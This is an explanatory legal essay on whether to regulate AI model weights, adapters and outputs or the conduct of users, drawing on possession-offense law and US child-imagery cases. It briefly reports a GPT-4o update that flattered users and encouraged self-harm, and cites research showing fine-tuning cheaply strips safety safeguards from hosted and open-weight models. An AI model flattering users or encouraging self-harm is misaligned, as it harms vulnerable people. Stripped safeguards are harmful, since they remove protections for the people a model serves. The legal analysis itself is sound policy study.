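# Regulating AI Model Weights and Outputs Versus Regulating Conduct

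## Weights, outputs and conduct: what each kind of rule controls

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that learns from many examples how to turn an input, such as a typed request, into an output, such as a paragraph, a picture or working software. A model that drafts a letter to a bank can also draft a letter that impersonates the bank, and an image model that designs a film poster can also put a classmate's face on a naked body. Governments that want less of this kind of fraud and abuse can control the file that makes the model work or the material that the model produces. Alternatively, they can restrict neither and punish people for what they do with them, which is roughly how the law treats hammers and photocopiers.

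Legal systems have long regulated both things and conduct. Possessing certain drugs, guns or child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can be a crime in itself, whereas fraud and burglary require an act. AI has reopened the choice between these approaches because many developers now publish model weights, and nobody can recall them once they are published.

### The file, the code and the output

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, defines them as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to inputs. Training consists of running the model on many examples and adjusting the numbers slightly each time. According to the newsletter article *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a large model has hundreds of billions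 of weights, stored in a file that can reach several hundred gigabytes. A single project also produces several sets of weights: snapshots from partway through training, the finished model, and any later modified versions. "The weights" of a model may therefore refer to several related files, which matters to anyone drafting a statute about them.

Source code differs from weights because programmers write it and other programmers can read it. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) distinguishes training code, which determines how the model learns from its data, from inference code, which determines how the finished model processes an input. It compares the code to a building's blueprint and the weights to the furniture, since the furniture determines how people use the building. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*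 (Rozenshtein, 2024) prints the code and the weights of a toy model side by side. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but the weights are a list of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot interpret by reading.

However, the weights are unusable by themselves. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a language model as open-weight only if the weights come with a full account of the model's architecture, enough code to run it, and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units the model processes. Young (2026) recounts in *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?* that Meta published the inference code along with the weights when it released LLaMA in February 2023.

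An output is whatever the model produces when somebody runs it. The weights can generate an indefinite number of outputs, most of which nobody will ever request, rather than storing them like photographs in a folder. A court can judge an output by looking at the picture or reading the text, but if it has to judge a weights file, the file's use depends on later requests, usually by people other than its maker.

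### Hosted and open-weight models

The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests through a chat page or an interface that other software can call. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download and run on their own or rented machines. People often call such models "open source", but most developers withhold the training data and training code, and some attach conditions to the weights. Meta's license for Llama, for instance, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separate terms, and an accompanying policy lists uses that Meta forbids.

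After release, a developer has much more control over a hosted model than over an open-weight one. The company behind a hosted model can check who its customers are, screen requests and answers, watch for patterns of abuse, and change or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI could stop distributing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, but it could not change or withdraw the copies they already had. A filter outside the model would not help either, because whoever runs the model can switch it off.

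Websites that store models for download, such as Hugging Face, can remove a file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) regards removal as a significant barrier to casual users but a weak one against determined people, who can find a copy elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server from which to delete the file. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release.

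This contrast has two qualifications. First, running the largest models takes expensive hardware and expertise, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of the most capable open weights to be concentrated among well-resourced actors (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Second, many businesses use open weights without handling the file, because another company runs the model for them. According to *Unlocking the Weights*, a memorandum from the law firm Cooley, a business that runs the model itself takes on security, monitoring and safeguards against improper content, while one that pays another company to run it may get some of these by contract.

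### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning is further training that changes what an existing model does. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes, and somebody else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of the original training.

The cheapest common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Much of a model's computation is multiplying a list of numbers *x* by a large grid of weights *W*. LoRA freezes *W* and learns two thin grids, *B* and *A*, so that the adapted model computes *Wx + BAx* instead of *Wx*. Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With a "rank" of 16, *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 131,072 numbers, less than one percent of the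 original. In *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, Kliukovkin (2026) found a median rank of 16 across 7,051 public adapters. For a Google model of nine billion weights, *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports adapters of 4.5 million to 36 million numbers, or 0.05% to 0.39% of the whole. An adapter file therefore takes up megabytes instead of gigabytes. Its owner can keep it separate and load it alongside the base model, or merge it permanently into a full copy of the weights.

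*Adapters as Data* (2026) estimates that public repositories now hold hundreds of thousands of these adapters. Lawmakers have focused mostly on those used to make deepfakes. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched two repositories and found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for producing images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them about 15 million times since late 2022. Most were LoRA adapters, which a hobbyist could make in about 15 minutes with as few as 20 photographs and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Of some 2,000 variants they examined more closely, 96% depicted women, with no sign that any of the women had agreed. These counts probably understate the total because they cover only variants posted publicly.

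Adapters make statutes harder to draft. An adapter gives a base model a particular purpose but produces nothing without it, while the base model supplies nearly all of the capability and may have many innocent uses. If a statute forbids "a model made to produce" some class of image, its drafters have to decide whether that means the adapter, the base model, or the two together.

Customers can also fine-tune some hosted models through paid services that don't give them the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from both OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open Llama 2. With a hosted model, however, the company can inspect a fine-tuning job and refuse it.

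### From training to harm

There are usually several steps between building a model and someone being injured, and different people control different steps. A rule can apply to any of them.

| Step | Who is in charge of it | A rule that can attach there |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | Safety duties once training uses more than a set amount of computing power |
| Release | The developer | A test, a license or an export permit before the weights go out |
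| Download | The repository and the person downloading | A duty to remove a file on notice; a ban on having it |
| Adaptation | Anyone with the weights | A ban on making or supplying a version built for a forbidden purpose |
| Output | The user, and the company running a hosted model | A duty to label synthetic content; a ban on making or keeping certain images |
| Harmful act | The user | The ordinary law of fraud, threats, hacking or sexual abuse |

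Several of these rules already exist. The EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law require safety disclosures mainly for models trained with more than 10^25 and 10^26 calculations respectively, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). The AI Act also requires providers of image and video generators to mark outputs as synthetic. This requirement is much less effective for open weights, because a person running the model at home can remove the marking. Among rules on conduct, the UK's Online Safety Act prohibited sharing sexual deepfakes. Hawkins and colleagues report that it was criticized for not also prohibiting their creation.

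The parties near the top of the table are few and easy to find. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American firms building the most advanced systems at five to ten. Those near the bottom may number in the millions and live anywhere. But lawmakers have to write a rule at the top before they know what a particular user will do, and it burdens every later use, good or bad. A rule at the bottom can be applied to what actually happened.

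Real cases do not always include every step. A thief can copy the weights of a hosted model without a release, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. One person may adapt a model and thousands of others download the result. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass between many parties in several countries, which makes it hard to determine afterwards who was responsible for what.

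### Rules about things and rules about acts

An artifact-based rule applies when a person makes, has, supplies or exports a thing, whether or not harm follows. A conduct-based rule applies when a person commits a harmful act, attempts one, or fails to take the care the law requires.

A legislature could forbid anyone to own a lock pick, which would make the locksmith and the burglar equally guilty. It could let people own picks but restrict who may sell them, or to whom. It could also leave picks unregulated and punish burglary, with or without tools. Many legislatures have chosen something in between and made it a crime to carry burglar's tools with the intention of using them, which English law calls going equipped for stealing. The prosecutor must then prove both that the person had the tools and what they meant to do with them. A law on sales can similarly punish only sellers who know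 what the buyer intends to do.

AI law contains a similar mixture, which Ball and Ramakrishnan usefully separate by asking what triggers a rule and what the rule then requires. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which combined a trigger based on the model with requirements about conduct. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and, after an amendment, at least $100 million in computing costs. It would have required their developers to file a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

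### Some legal terms

Most serious crimes have two parts, an act and a mental element. The mental element is what the person must know, intend or be careless about. It carries a great deal of weight in rules about things, because it is often all that separates the locksmith from the burglar. (For a crime of possession, the law treats knowingly having the thing as the act.)

Inchoate offenses, such as attempt and conspiracy, are crimes of working toward another crime. They allow police to intervene before anyone is hurt, even in a legal system that punishes only conduct. Police can arrest a man who is forcing a window, or two people who have agreed to rob a house and begun to prepare, but they generally cannot arrest someone who owns a lock pick and has made no plans.

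The remaining terms come from American constitutional law. In a facial challenge, a party asks a court to strike down a statute as written. In free speech cases, this can succeed if the statute restricts a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may properly forbid. In an as-applied challenge, which would leave the statute in force, a defendant argues only that the Constitution bars its use against them. The defendant might be a researcher who keeps an abusive adapter to build a detector for it. British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can read it narrowly, or declare it incompatible with human rights law and leave Parliament to decide what to do.

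American courts apply different levels of scrutiny to laws that restrict speech. Strict scrutiny, the usual test for laws that single out speech by its content, requires a compelling government interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it. Intermediate scrutiny, the test for laws with a purpose other than restricting the message, requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and a burden on speech no greater than necessary. Commentators disagree about which test, if either, applies to model weights. Rozenshtein argues that distributing weights is not generally speech, while another essay in Lawfare argues that strict scrutiny applies to restrictions on language models.

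A prior restraint forbids publication in advance or requires official permission for it, and American courts are especially hostile to such restraints. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed the State Department's permission to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it, and did not get it. A federal district court held that the restriction on the paper was an unconstitutional prior restraint, and it treated the source code as speech too. An appeals court agreed about the code but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, which then settled. A rule that made developers obtain a license before publishing weights would have a similar structure. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the legal weak points of model licensing and one other proposal.

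When is it justified to control a model's weights or outputs rather than wait for harmful conduct, and when is it workable? A ban on a file may be fair but useless if copies are already widespread when it takes effect. It may also be fully enforceable yet mostly restrict people who would never have harmed anyone.

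## How a crime of possession works

The strictest artifact-based rule makes it a crime to possess the artifact. Legislatures ban possession of heroin, hand grenades and anthrax this way, and British legislation on image generators extends the approach to AI models. English judges once doubted that possession could be a crime.

### Whether possession is an act

In *R v Dugdale* (1853), prosecutors accused a London dealer in pornography of obtaining obscene prints, and separately of keeping them, in order to publish them. The Court of Queen's Bench held that only the obtaining was a crime, because it was an act. Someone who merely kept the prints might have acquired them innocently and decided to publish them later, and the common law did not punish intentions alone.

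The ruling limited what judges could punish without a statute, but it did not limit Parliament. Dubber (2001), in *Policing Possession*, points out that English courts threw out possession charges for lack of an act only if the charges rested on judge-made common law. The objection did not apply when a prosecutor could rely on a statute, as in a 1772 case under an act against counterfeiting coins. Four years after Dugdale's case, Parliament also passed the *Obscene Publications Act*, which let magistrates authorize searches for obscene books and prints, so the police could reach a dealer's stock without charging anyone with possession.

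The moral worry behind the objection remained. If possession is a condition, punishing it looks like punishing someone for being ill. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made narcotics addiction a crime. But as Dubber notes, the Court took care to add that states could still punish unauthorized possession of narcotics.

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute completed in 1962 for state legislatures to copy, contains the usual modern rule. Under section 2.01(4), possession counts as an act if the person knowingly obtained or received the thing, or was aware of controlling it for long enough to have been able to get rid of it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Possession as voluntary act* (1961) is almost identical. If a stranger slips a packet of cocaine into someone's bag, the owner commits no crime before finding it, and has some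 time afterwards to get rid of it.

This makes some possession an omission, a failure to get rid of something. Dubber objects that criminal law normally punishes omissions only when a person had a duty to act, and that the only duty here comes from the ban on possession itself. Deriving the duty from the ban is circular, but the objection seems weak against a statute that creates the duty clearly and gives people time to comply, though it is much stronger against one that does neither.

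### Control and knowledge

A person can possess something without touching it. A criminal law textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong distinguishes actual possession, where the item is on or very near the person, from constructive possession, where it is somewhere the person controls, such as a house or a car. Several people can have constructive possession of the same object.

Control of a computer file depends on access to it. In *R v Porter* (2006), the English Court of Appeal held that a man did not possess indecent images on his computer if he had deleted them and could no longer retrieve them. By the same reasoning, someone who stores a model on a rented remote server possesses its weights, but a customer who sends requests to a hosted model does not, even if the answers are dangerous.

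The holder must normally know that the thing is there, and may also have to know what it is. Commentary published by the Hawaii State Legislature on the state's version of the Model Penal Code rule treats awareness of the physical object as part of the act, and awareness of its particular qualities as part of the mental element. The New Jersey Courts' *Possession* (2018), a standard jury instruction, requires the holder to know both that they have the item and what its character is. It also excludes fleeting control.

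The leading American case on whether a defendant must know what he possesses is the US Supreme Court's *Staples v. United States* (1994). Police and federal agents who searched Staples's home found an AR-15, a rifle that normally fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. Somebody had filed away a metal stop and fitted parts from the military M-16 so the rifle could fire continuously. Federal law classes such a weapon as a machine gun and punishes possession of an unregistered one with up to ten years in prison. Staples testified that the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it and that he did not know it could. The trial judge told the jury that this did not matter as long as he knew he had a dangerous device of a type likely to be regulated, and the jury convicted him.

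The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Although the statute did not mention knowledge, the justices read it as requiring proof that Staples knew of the features that made his rifle a machine gun. Under earlier cases, a man with unregistered grenades could be guilty without knowing they were unregistered, because nobody would be surprised to learn that having grenades is not innocent, but a man with food stamps had to know he was not authorized to have them. The majority refused to treat all guns like grenades, because about half of American homes contained a gun and a converted rifle may look no different from the outside. The long possible sentence was another reason to require knowledge. Justice Stevens, dissenting, would have asked only whether the item was dangerous enough to alert its owner that it was likely to be regulated.

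*Staples* interprets a statute, and the majority acknowledged that Congress could expressly remove the knowledge requirement. Other legal systems have been harsher. In *R v Howells* (1977), a man believed his revolver was an antique, which the law would have exempted. It was a modern reproduction, and the English Court of Appeal upheld his conviction. Possession of a handgun in Britain now usually carries a minimum sentence of five years. Dubber cites a Washington State case under which people could be guilty of possessing drugs without knowing they had anything at all. The state's supreme court held that rule unconstitutional in *State v. Blake* (2021).

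### Intentions and excuses

Many possession crimes require a further intent, meaning a plan to do something harmful with the thing. English law on carrying weapons in public treats some objects, such as knuckledusters, as offensive in themselves. Others, such as a hammer, become offensive weapons only if the person carrying them means to hurt somebody. Crimeline's report of *Lewis Szewczyk* (2019) recounts earlier rulings that a person who snatches up an ordinary object and attacks someone with it has not committed the carrying offense, because there was no such intent beforehand. (The attacker is still guilty of assault.)

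A legislature can instead leave intent out of the offense and let the holder give an explanation. Under the Explosive Substances Act 1883, which the UK Supreme Court (2020) considered in *R v Copeland*, a person who knowingly has explosives in suspicious circumstances is guilty unless they can show that they had them for a lawful purpose. Davis explains in a comment on the case that the prosecution must first prove the suspicious circumstances, and the burden then passes to the accused. Copeland argued that he had wanted to experiment and educate himself. The lower courts thought that this could never be a defense, but the Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that it could. Under such a rule, a hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards out of curiosity would need a similar argument.

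Some statutes also protect people who come across a forbidden thing and deal with it responsibly. Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 excuses a person who takes possession of a drug to hand it over as soon as possible to someone authorized to have it. Under US federal law, a person with fewer than three images of CSAM has a defense if they promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. Other defenses are hard to apply to possession. Dubber describes a passenger who grabs a gun from under a car seat and shoots an armed carjacker in the leg. In New York, self-defense would excuse the shooting but not the unlicensed possession of the gun.

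### Designs compared

The statutes below combine these elements in different ways. Penalties are maximum prison terms, and the drug penalty is for a first offense.

| Design | Statute | What the prosecutor must prove | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare possession | US controlled drugs, 21 U.S.C. 844 | The person knowingly had a controlled drug without a valid prescription | 1 year |
| Possession by barred persons | US biological agents, 18 U.S.C. 175b | A person in a barred category, such as a convicted felon, knowingly had a listed agent | 10 years |
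| Possession without a peaceful purpose | US biological agents, 18 U.S.C. 175(b) | The person knowingly had an agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justified | 10 years |
| Possession for use in theft | UK Theft Act 1968, s.25 | Away from home, the person had an article for use in burglary or theft | 3 years |
| Possession for use in fraud | UK Fraud Act 2006, s.6 | Anywhere, the person had an article for use in fraud | 5 years |
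| Dual-use hacking tools | UK Computer Misuse Act 1990, s.3A | The person made, supplied or obtained a tool intending its use in a computer crime, or supplied it believing such use likely | 2 years |
| Purpose-built hacking tools | German Criminal Code, s.202c | The person prepared a data crime by making, obtaining or supplying a program whose purpose is such a crime | 2 years |

The rules on biological agents vary with the holder and the purpose. A convicted felon may not possess a listed agent, even for legitimate research. Other people must register to hold one, and a separate rule prohibits types or quantities that peaceful work would not explain. Possessing an agent for use as a weapon can be punished by life imprisonment. A list makes clear which agents are restricted, but a drafting error can leave one off. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge of possessing ricin under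 section 175b because an outdated cross-reference had omitted ricin from the list, and Congress had to fix the statute.

The English possession offenses for theft and fraud depend on what a person intends to do with an object rather than on what the object is. Having a screwdriver is enough if the person intends it for use in a burglary, by themselves or somebody else, and the prosecutor need not identify a particular house. Under the Theft Act, having an article made or adapted for burglary is evidence of that intent. The Fraud Act defines "article" to include any program or data in electronic form, so it already applies to a weights file that somebody keeps for writing fraudulent emails, although it doesn't mention models.

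Hacking tools are probably the closest precedent for AI models, since security testers and criminals use the same software. The British and German statutes both require that a person make, obtain or supply a tool, so merely keeping one is not an offense. The judges drew the same line in *Dugdale*. The British offense is still broad for suppliers, because a person who publishes a useful testing tool may well believe that some criminal is likely to use it.

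Germany's section 202c caused similar alarm when it took effect in 2007. The head of a security company, a computer science professor and another computer user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2009 the court declined to hear the complaints because, on its reading, the section did not threaten them. The section covers a program only if someone developed or modified it to commit such crimes, and observable facts must show that purpose. A program is not covered just because it could be used for crime. Even a tester who obtains real malware commits no offense if the aim is to test a system with its owner's consent, because the section applies only to someone who is preparing a crime.

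### Why legislatures punish possession

The law of attempt usually lets the police intervene only at a late stage. English law requires an act that is more than merely preparatory, and the Model Penal Code requires a substantial step toward the crime. A possession offense applies earlier, when a person has the means to commit a crime but may have no settled plan. If someone has a pathogen that could kill thousands of people, the police may not have enough time to act between possession and an attempt.

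Possession is also easier to prove. An object found in a search may be enough, whereas a burglary conviction requires the prosecutor to connect the defendant to a particular building. Dubber reports that police in New York State made 106,565 arrests for possession offenses in 1998, 17.9% of all arrests. Of the people arrested, 33,219 went to prison or jail, but only 295 cases ended in a verdict, which Dubber attributes to guilty pleas. Since 129 of those verdicts were acquittals, the charge was apparently harder to prove at trial than the number of pleas suggests, although defendants with good cases were presumably the most willing to go to trial.

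Presumptions make proof easier still. Under the New York rules that Dubber describes, being in the same car or room as a drug could be enough to conclude that a person knowingly possessed it. The defendant then had to persuade a jury otherwise or accept a plea bargain. A possession charge can also produce a conviction when the main charge fails. One New York court acquitted a man of several burglaries but convicted him of possessing property stolen in one of them and sentenced him to 25 years to life.

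### Objections and replies

A possession offense punishes people who have not yet harmed anyone and may never do so. In *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, Husak (1995) concludes that a man called Green violates nobody's rights by owning burglar's tools. It is not convincing to say that he violates the rights of a neighbor, or of everyone who would lose something if he became a burglar. Husak argues that such offenses must be justified instead by the reduction of risk, and that this justification has its own limits.

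Three of these limits are especially useful here. First, the law must aim to prevent a harm that the state could make it a crime to cause deliberately. Husak's example is failing to save money. Because that is not a crime, the state may not punish people for raising the risk that they will fail to save. Second, the person must be highly culpable with respect to the eventual harm. Selling a gun makes a gun crime more likely, but this alone does not justify punishing the seller. Third, the forbidden conduct must actually increase the risk. In attempt and conspiracy, the intended crime is part of the charge, and people who intend a crime usually do make it more likely. A bare possession offense does not specify a later crime, so one has to guess which harm it is meant to prevent before asking whether it does so.

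Husak accepts some possession crimes, such as possessing burglar's tools. The English criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth took a firmer position in 2011, arguing that many possession offenses aimed at the risk of serious harm are unfair, except those that require proof of a further intent or punish a failure to keep a dangerous object safely. A person who has a gun but no plan to use it can still decide never to use it, and a fair law should treat them as able to make that decision. A law based on Ashworth's second exception, a neglected option for AI, would let a developer hold dangerous weights but punish it for securing them badly.

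The best reply is that some harms are grave enough to justify prevention. Sorell, in *The Scope of Serious Crime and Preventive Justice*, defends highly intrusive preventive measures, including crimes of preparation, against the gravest crimes, such as terrorism in the form of mass killing, but opposes extending them to much less serious offenses. This seems right for smallpox, where a single wrong decision could be catastrophic and the state can't compensate the victims afterwards. The argument is much weaker for a ban on software that helps people commit ordinary fraud. Prevention may also have no natural stopping point. *Democratic limits to preventive criminal law* traces offenses of this kind to a liberal principle pursued so far that it undermines the possibility of collective self-government.

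Critics also object that these offenses shift the burden of proof. The prosecutor can prove possession of an object instead of a plan, and leave the defendant to explain it. Defenders can answer that the holder knows best why they have a jar of explosive. The two steps in *Copeland* are a reasonable compromise, since the state must first establish grounds for suspicion. Another compromise is to require the defendant to produce some evidence of an innocent explanation, which the prosecution must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt. In *R v Lambert* (2001), most of the Law Lords favored reading a defense in British drug law that way. Neither compromise helps a defendant who pleads guilty to avoid the risk of a far worse penalty after a trial.

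Dubber's main complaint is selective enforcement. American vagrancy laws once let the police arrest "suspicious persons" and "habitual loafers", and courts began striking them down in the 1960s. Dubber argues that possession offenses took over their function and serve it better, because they apply inside the home, carry much longer sentences, and do not openly describe types of people. American courts have placed few constitutional limits on these offenses, though they do protect obscene material that people keep at home. The exceptions to possession offenses still distinguish between types of people. Felons and many foreigners may not have guns, while other people in New York needed a license from an official who judged whether they were "of good moral character".

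Husak argues that complaints about a law being costly, ineffective or open to abuse apply equally to laws that nearly everybody supports, such as those against domestic violence. Selective enforcement is therefore not enough to condemn a possession offense. But possession gives the police more choice about whom to pursue than most crimes do, because so many people have something forbidden and nobody comes forward as a victim. The police would have a very wide choice if the law banned a common type of computer file.

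### When possession is a fair proxy for harm

The cases and arguments suggest five conditions for a crime of possession. The thing has few innocent uses, the harm it threatens is grave, an ordinary holder can recognize it, the law punishes only those who know what they have, and a holder has a practical way to give it up. Hand grenades meet these conditions fairly well. A general-purpose open-weight model does not, but an adapter built for one criminal purpose comes much closer.

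Possession is evidence of danger only if most holders are dangerous. Most people who download a popular open-weight model want it for ordinary work, so having one is almost no evidence that a person is dangerous. Having an adapter trained on a particular woman's photographs to produce nude images of her is much stronger evidence, unless she made it or agreed to it. For such files, the German court's test seems workable, because a prosecutor could point to the training pictures, the file's name or the advertisement that came with it. The statute would still need an exception for people who build detectors or investigate abuse.

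**Grave harm.** A model that materially helped someone make a pathogen would meet this condition, and so, on a smaller scale, might a model built for sexual abuse. Husak's causal limit is harder to meet because it depends on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Someone with a vial of anthrax is most of the way to a weapon, but someone with a file explaining how to make one still has to do the laboratory work. The law must also specify the harm. A ban on "possession of a dangerous model" doesn't, so one cannot test whether it reduces the risk.

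A crime of possession works best when people can recognize the banned object, and model weights are hard to recognize. A grenade can be identified on sight, but a weights file gives its holder no visible sign of what the model will produce, especially after someone has merged an adapter into it. In *Staples*, the majority observed that firing a fully automatic weapon would immediately reveal to its owner what it was. The owner of a suspicious image model could likewise run it, but if the suspicion was correct, the test would create the forbidden image. The police can compare a file's digital fingerprint with those of known models, but this identifies only exact copies, because changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint.

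A law that defined a dangerous model as one whose safeguards a user could readily remove would also reach models that are harmless as they stand. Fine-tuning can cheaply strip the safeguards from open-weight models, so the law would cover most people who have one. The federal definition of a machine gun similarly includes a weapon that its owner could readily restore to automatic fire. In *Staples*, the parties assumed that virtually all semiautomatic guns could be converted, and the US Supreme Court noted that a test based on convertibility could therefore cover every owner of one.

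Drafters can write a knowledge requirement into any statute, but they have to decide what the person must know: that a file is on the computer, that the file is a model, that the model can produce forbidden material, or that somebody made it to do so. Only the last would reliably separate the buyer of an abusive adapter from a business that installed a program with a model inside it. A test that required only knowing that a model is powerful and likely to be regulated would resemble the jury instruction that the Supreme Court rejected in *Staples*. Presuming knowledge from a file's presence would be harsher still, because dozens of employees may have access to one company server and a public repository holds files that its staff have never opened.

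A ban on possession needs to give people a way to give up the file. Deleting a file is easier than disposing of a grenade, and under *Porter* a person who can no longer retrieve it no longer possesses it. Timing matters more, because a new ban would immediately turn lawfully downloaded files into contraband, including forgotten copies in backups. The Model Penal Code's rule excuses a person only until they are aware of the file and have had time to remove it, so a legislature would do well to set a fixed period for removal and publicize it. The law would also have to permit certain transfers. Someone who finds an abusive model and sends it to the police has made and supplied another copy, which is an offense under many bans unless the statute contains an exception like the one in British drug law.

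## Images of children who do not exist: what states may ban

A photograph of child sexual abuse is the standard example of a file that people can go to prison for merely having. An image generator can now produce a similar picture of a child who never lived. Whether a state may ban that picture too depends on why it may ban the photograph, and American judges have been working out the reasons since 1969. In August 2026, a unanimous panel of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Chicago, applied them to AI in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Judge Lee wrote for the panel that the First Amendment protected a man's possession of such AI-generated pictures at home, and two of the three judges asked the US Supreme Court for new guidance.

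### Obscene films and records of abuse

Obscenity is sexual material that has no First Amendment protection. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if, as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. States may ban the sale of obscenity, but the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that they may not punish someone for having it at home. Police searching a house in Georgia for evidence of illegal betting had found three reels of obscene film, and a jury had convicted the owner of possessing them. Georgia argued that it could protect people's minds from the effects of obscenity. The Court replied that the government has "no business" dictating what people read or watch alone at home.

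*New York v. Ferber* (1982) concerned a man who sold two films of children to an undercover officer. New York's highest court overturned his conviction because the statute also covered material that was not obscene. The Supreme Court reversed, making CSAM a separate category of unprotected speech whether or not it is obscene. It gave five reasons, according to the *Anderegg* opinion in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The state has an exceptionally strong interest in protecting children. The film is a permanent record of what happened to the child, and its circulation makes the injury worse. Sales give people a financial motive to make more. Such material has very little value, and the new category was consistent with earlier rulings on unprotected speech.

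Eight years later, Ohio prosecuted a man for keeping four such photographs at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court rejected his argument that *Stanley* protected him, because the two states had different purposes. Georgia had tried to control what a man thought, whereas Ohio wanted to destroy a market that exploited children and could reasonably expect that punishing possession would reduce production. The Court added that the pictures prolong the victim's injury and that abusers use them to seduce other children.

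### Harm in production and harm from viewing

None of these rulings covered images made without a real child. In 1996, Congress banned any image that "is, or appears to be," of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, including computer-generated images. An adult-film trade association, the publisher of a book on nudism, a painter of nudes and an erotic photographer challenged the ban.

The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Justice Kennedy's majority opinion (reproduced by FindLaw) first addresses the ban's breadth. The ban did not use the *Miller* test, so it applied even to works of serious value. Read literally, it covered a Renaissance painting of a scene from mythology, and one explicit scene in a film of *Romeo and Juliet* could have exposed anyone who owned the film to severe punishment.

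The government compared the banned images to those in *Ferber*, but Kennedy pointed out that *Ferber* was about how images were made. A virtual image "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The Court in *Ferber* had even suggested simulation, or a young-looking adult, for artists who needed such a scene, so the case could hardly support a law against simulation.

The government's remaining argument was that viewers might harm children. It said that abusers could show the images to children to persuade them to take part, and that the images stimulated people already attracted to children. Kennedy called the causal link to abuse "contingent and indirect" in the passage excerpted in vLex's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, because it depended on crimes that somebody might or might not commit. People can also use cartoons, video games and candy to lure children, but nobody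 would ban those things for that reason, and the state can punish whoever does the luring.

These cases support the rule that a ban on an image is easiest to justify if making the image harmed someone, and hardest if the ban rests on what viewers might later do. Husak and Ashworth similarly complain that crimes of possession punish people for harm they have not yet decided to cause, but in these cases that objection can defeat a statute. Obscenity law fits the rule badly, because a state may ban the sale of an obscene drawing even if making it harmed no one and no one can show that its buyers are dangerous. The justification is historical, since American law has long treated obscenity as outside the freedom of speech.

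Altered pictures of real children fall between these categories. The 1996 law also covered "morphing", in which someone changes an innocent photograph so that the child appears to be engaged in sexual activity. Nobody abused the child to make the picture, but its circulation may still harm the child. The challengers did not contest this part of the law. Kennedy remarked that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are closer to those in *Ferber*, but he left the question undecided. Several federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions for them. This matters for AI because an adapter trained on photographs of one child produces pictures of an identifiable person, even if the pictures are entirely synthetic.

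### The PROTECT Act and offers of illegal images

Congress replaced the 1996 ban with the PROTECT Act of 2003. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) quotes at length from the Senate committee report, which described the bill as written to work within the limits of the 2002 decision. Prosecutors could establish their case by showing that an image was virtually indistinguishable from one of a real minor, but defendants had a complete defense if they could show that no actual minor was involved.

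The act also created an obscenity offense, now in the U.S. Code's *§ 1466A* (2023). It covers obscene depictions of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct in any medium, including cartoons and sculptures, and expressly does not require that the minor exist. Subsection (a) punishes producing, distributing or receiving such a depiction, or possessing it in order to distribute it, with five to 20 years in prison for a first offense. Subsection (b) punishes mere possession and has no minimum sentence for a first offense. As under the ordinary CSAM law, people charged with possession have a defense if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them.

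Both subsections also cover certain graphic images that lack serious value, even if they don't meet the rest of the *Miller* test. A federal district court in Iowa held this provision too broad in *United States v. Handley* (2008), which suggests that the statute depends heavily on the word "obscene".

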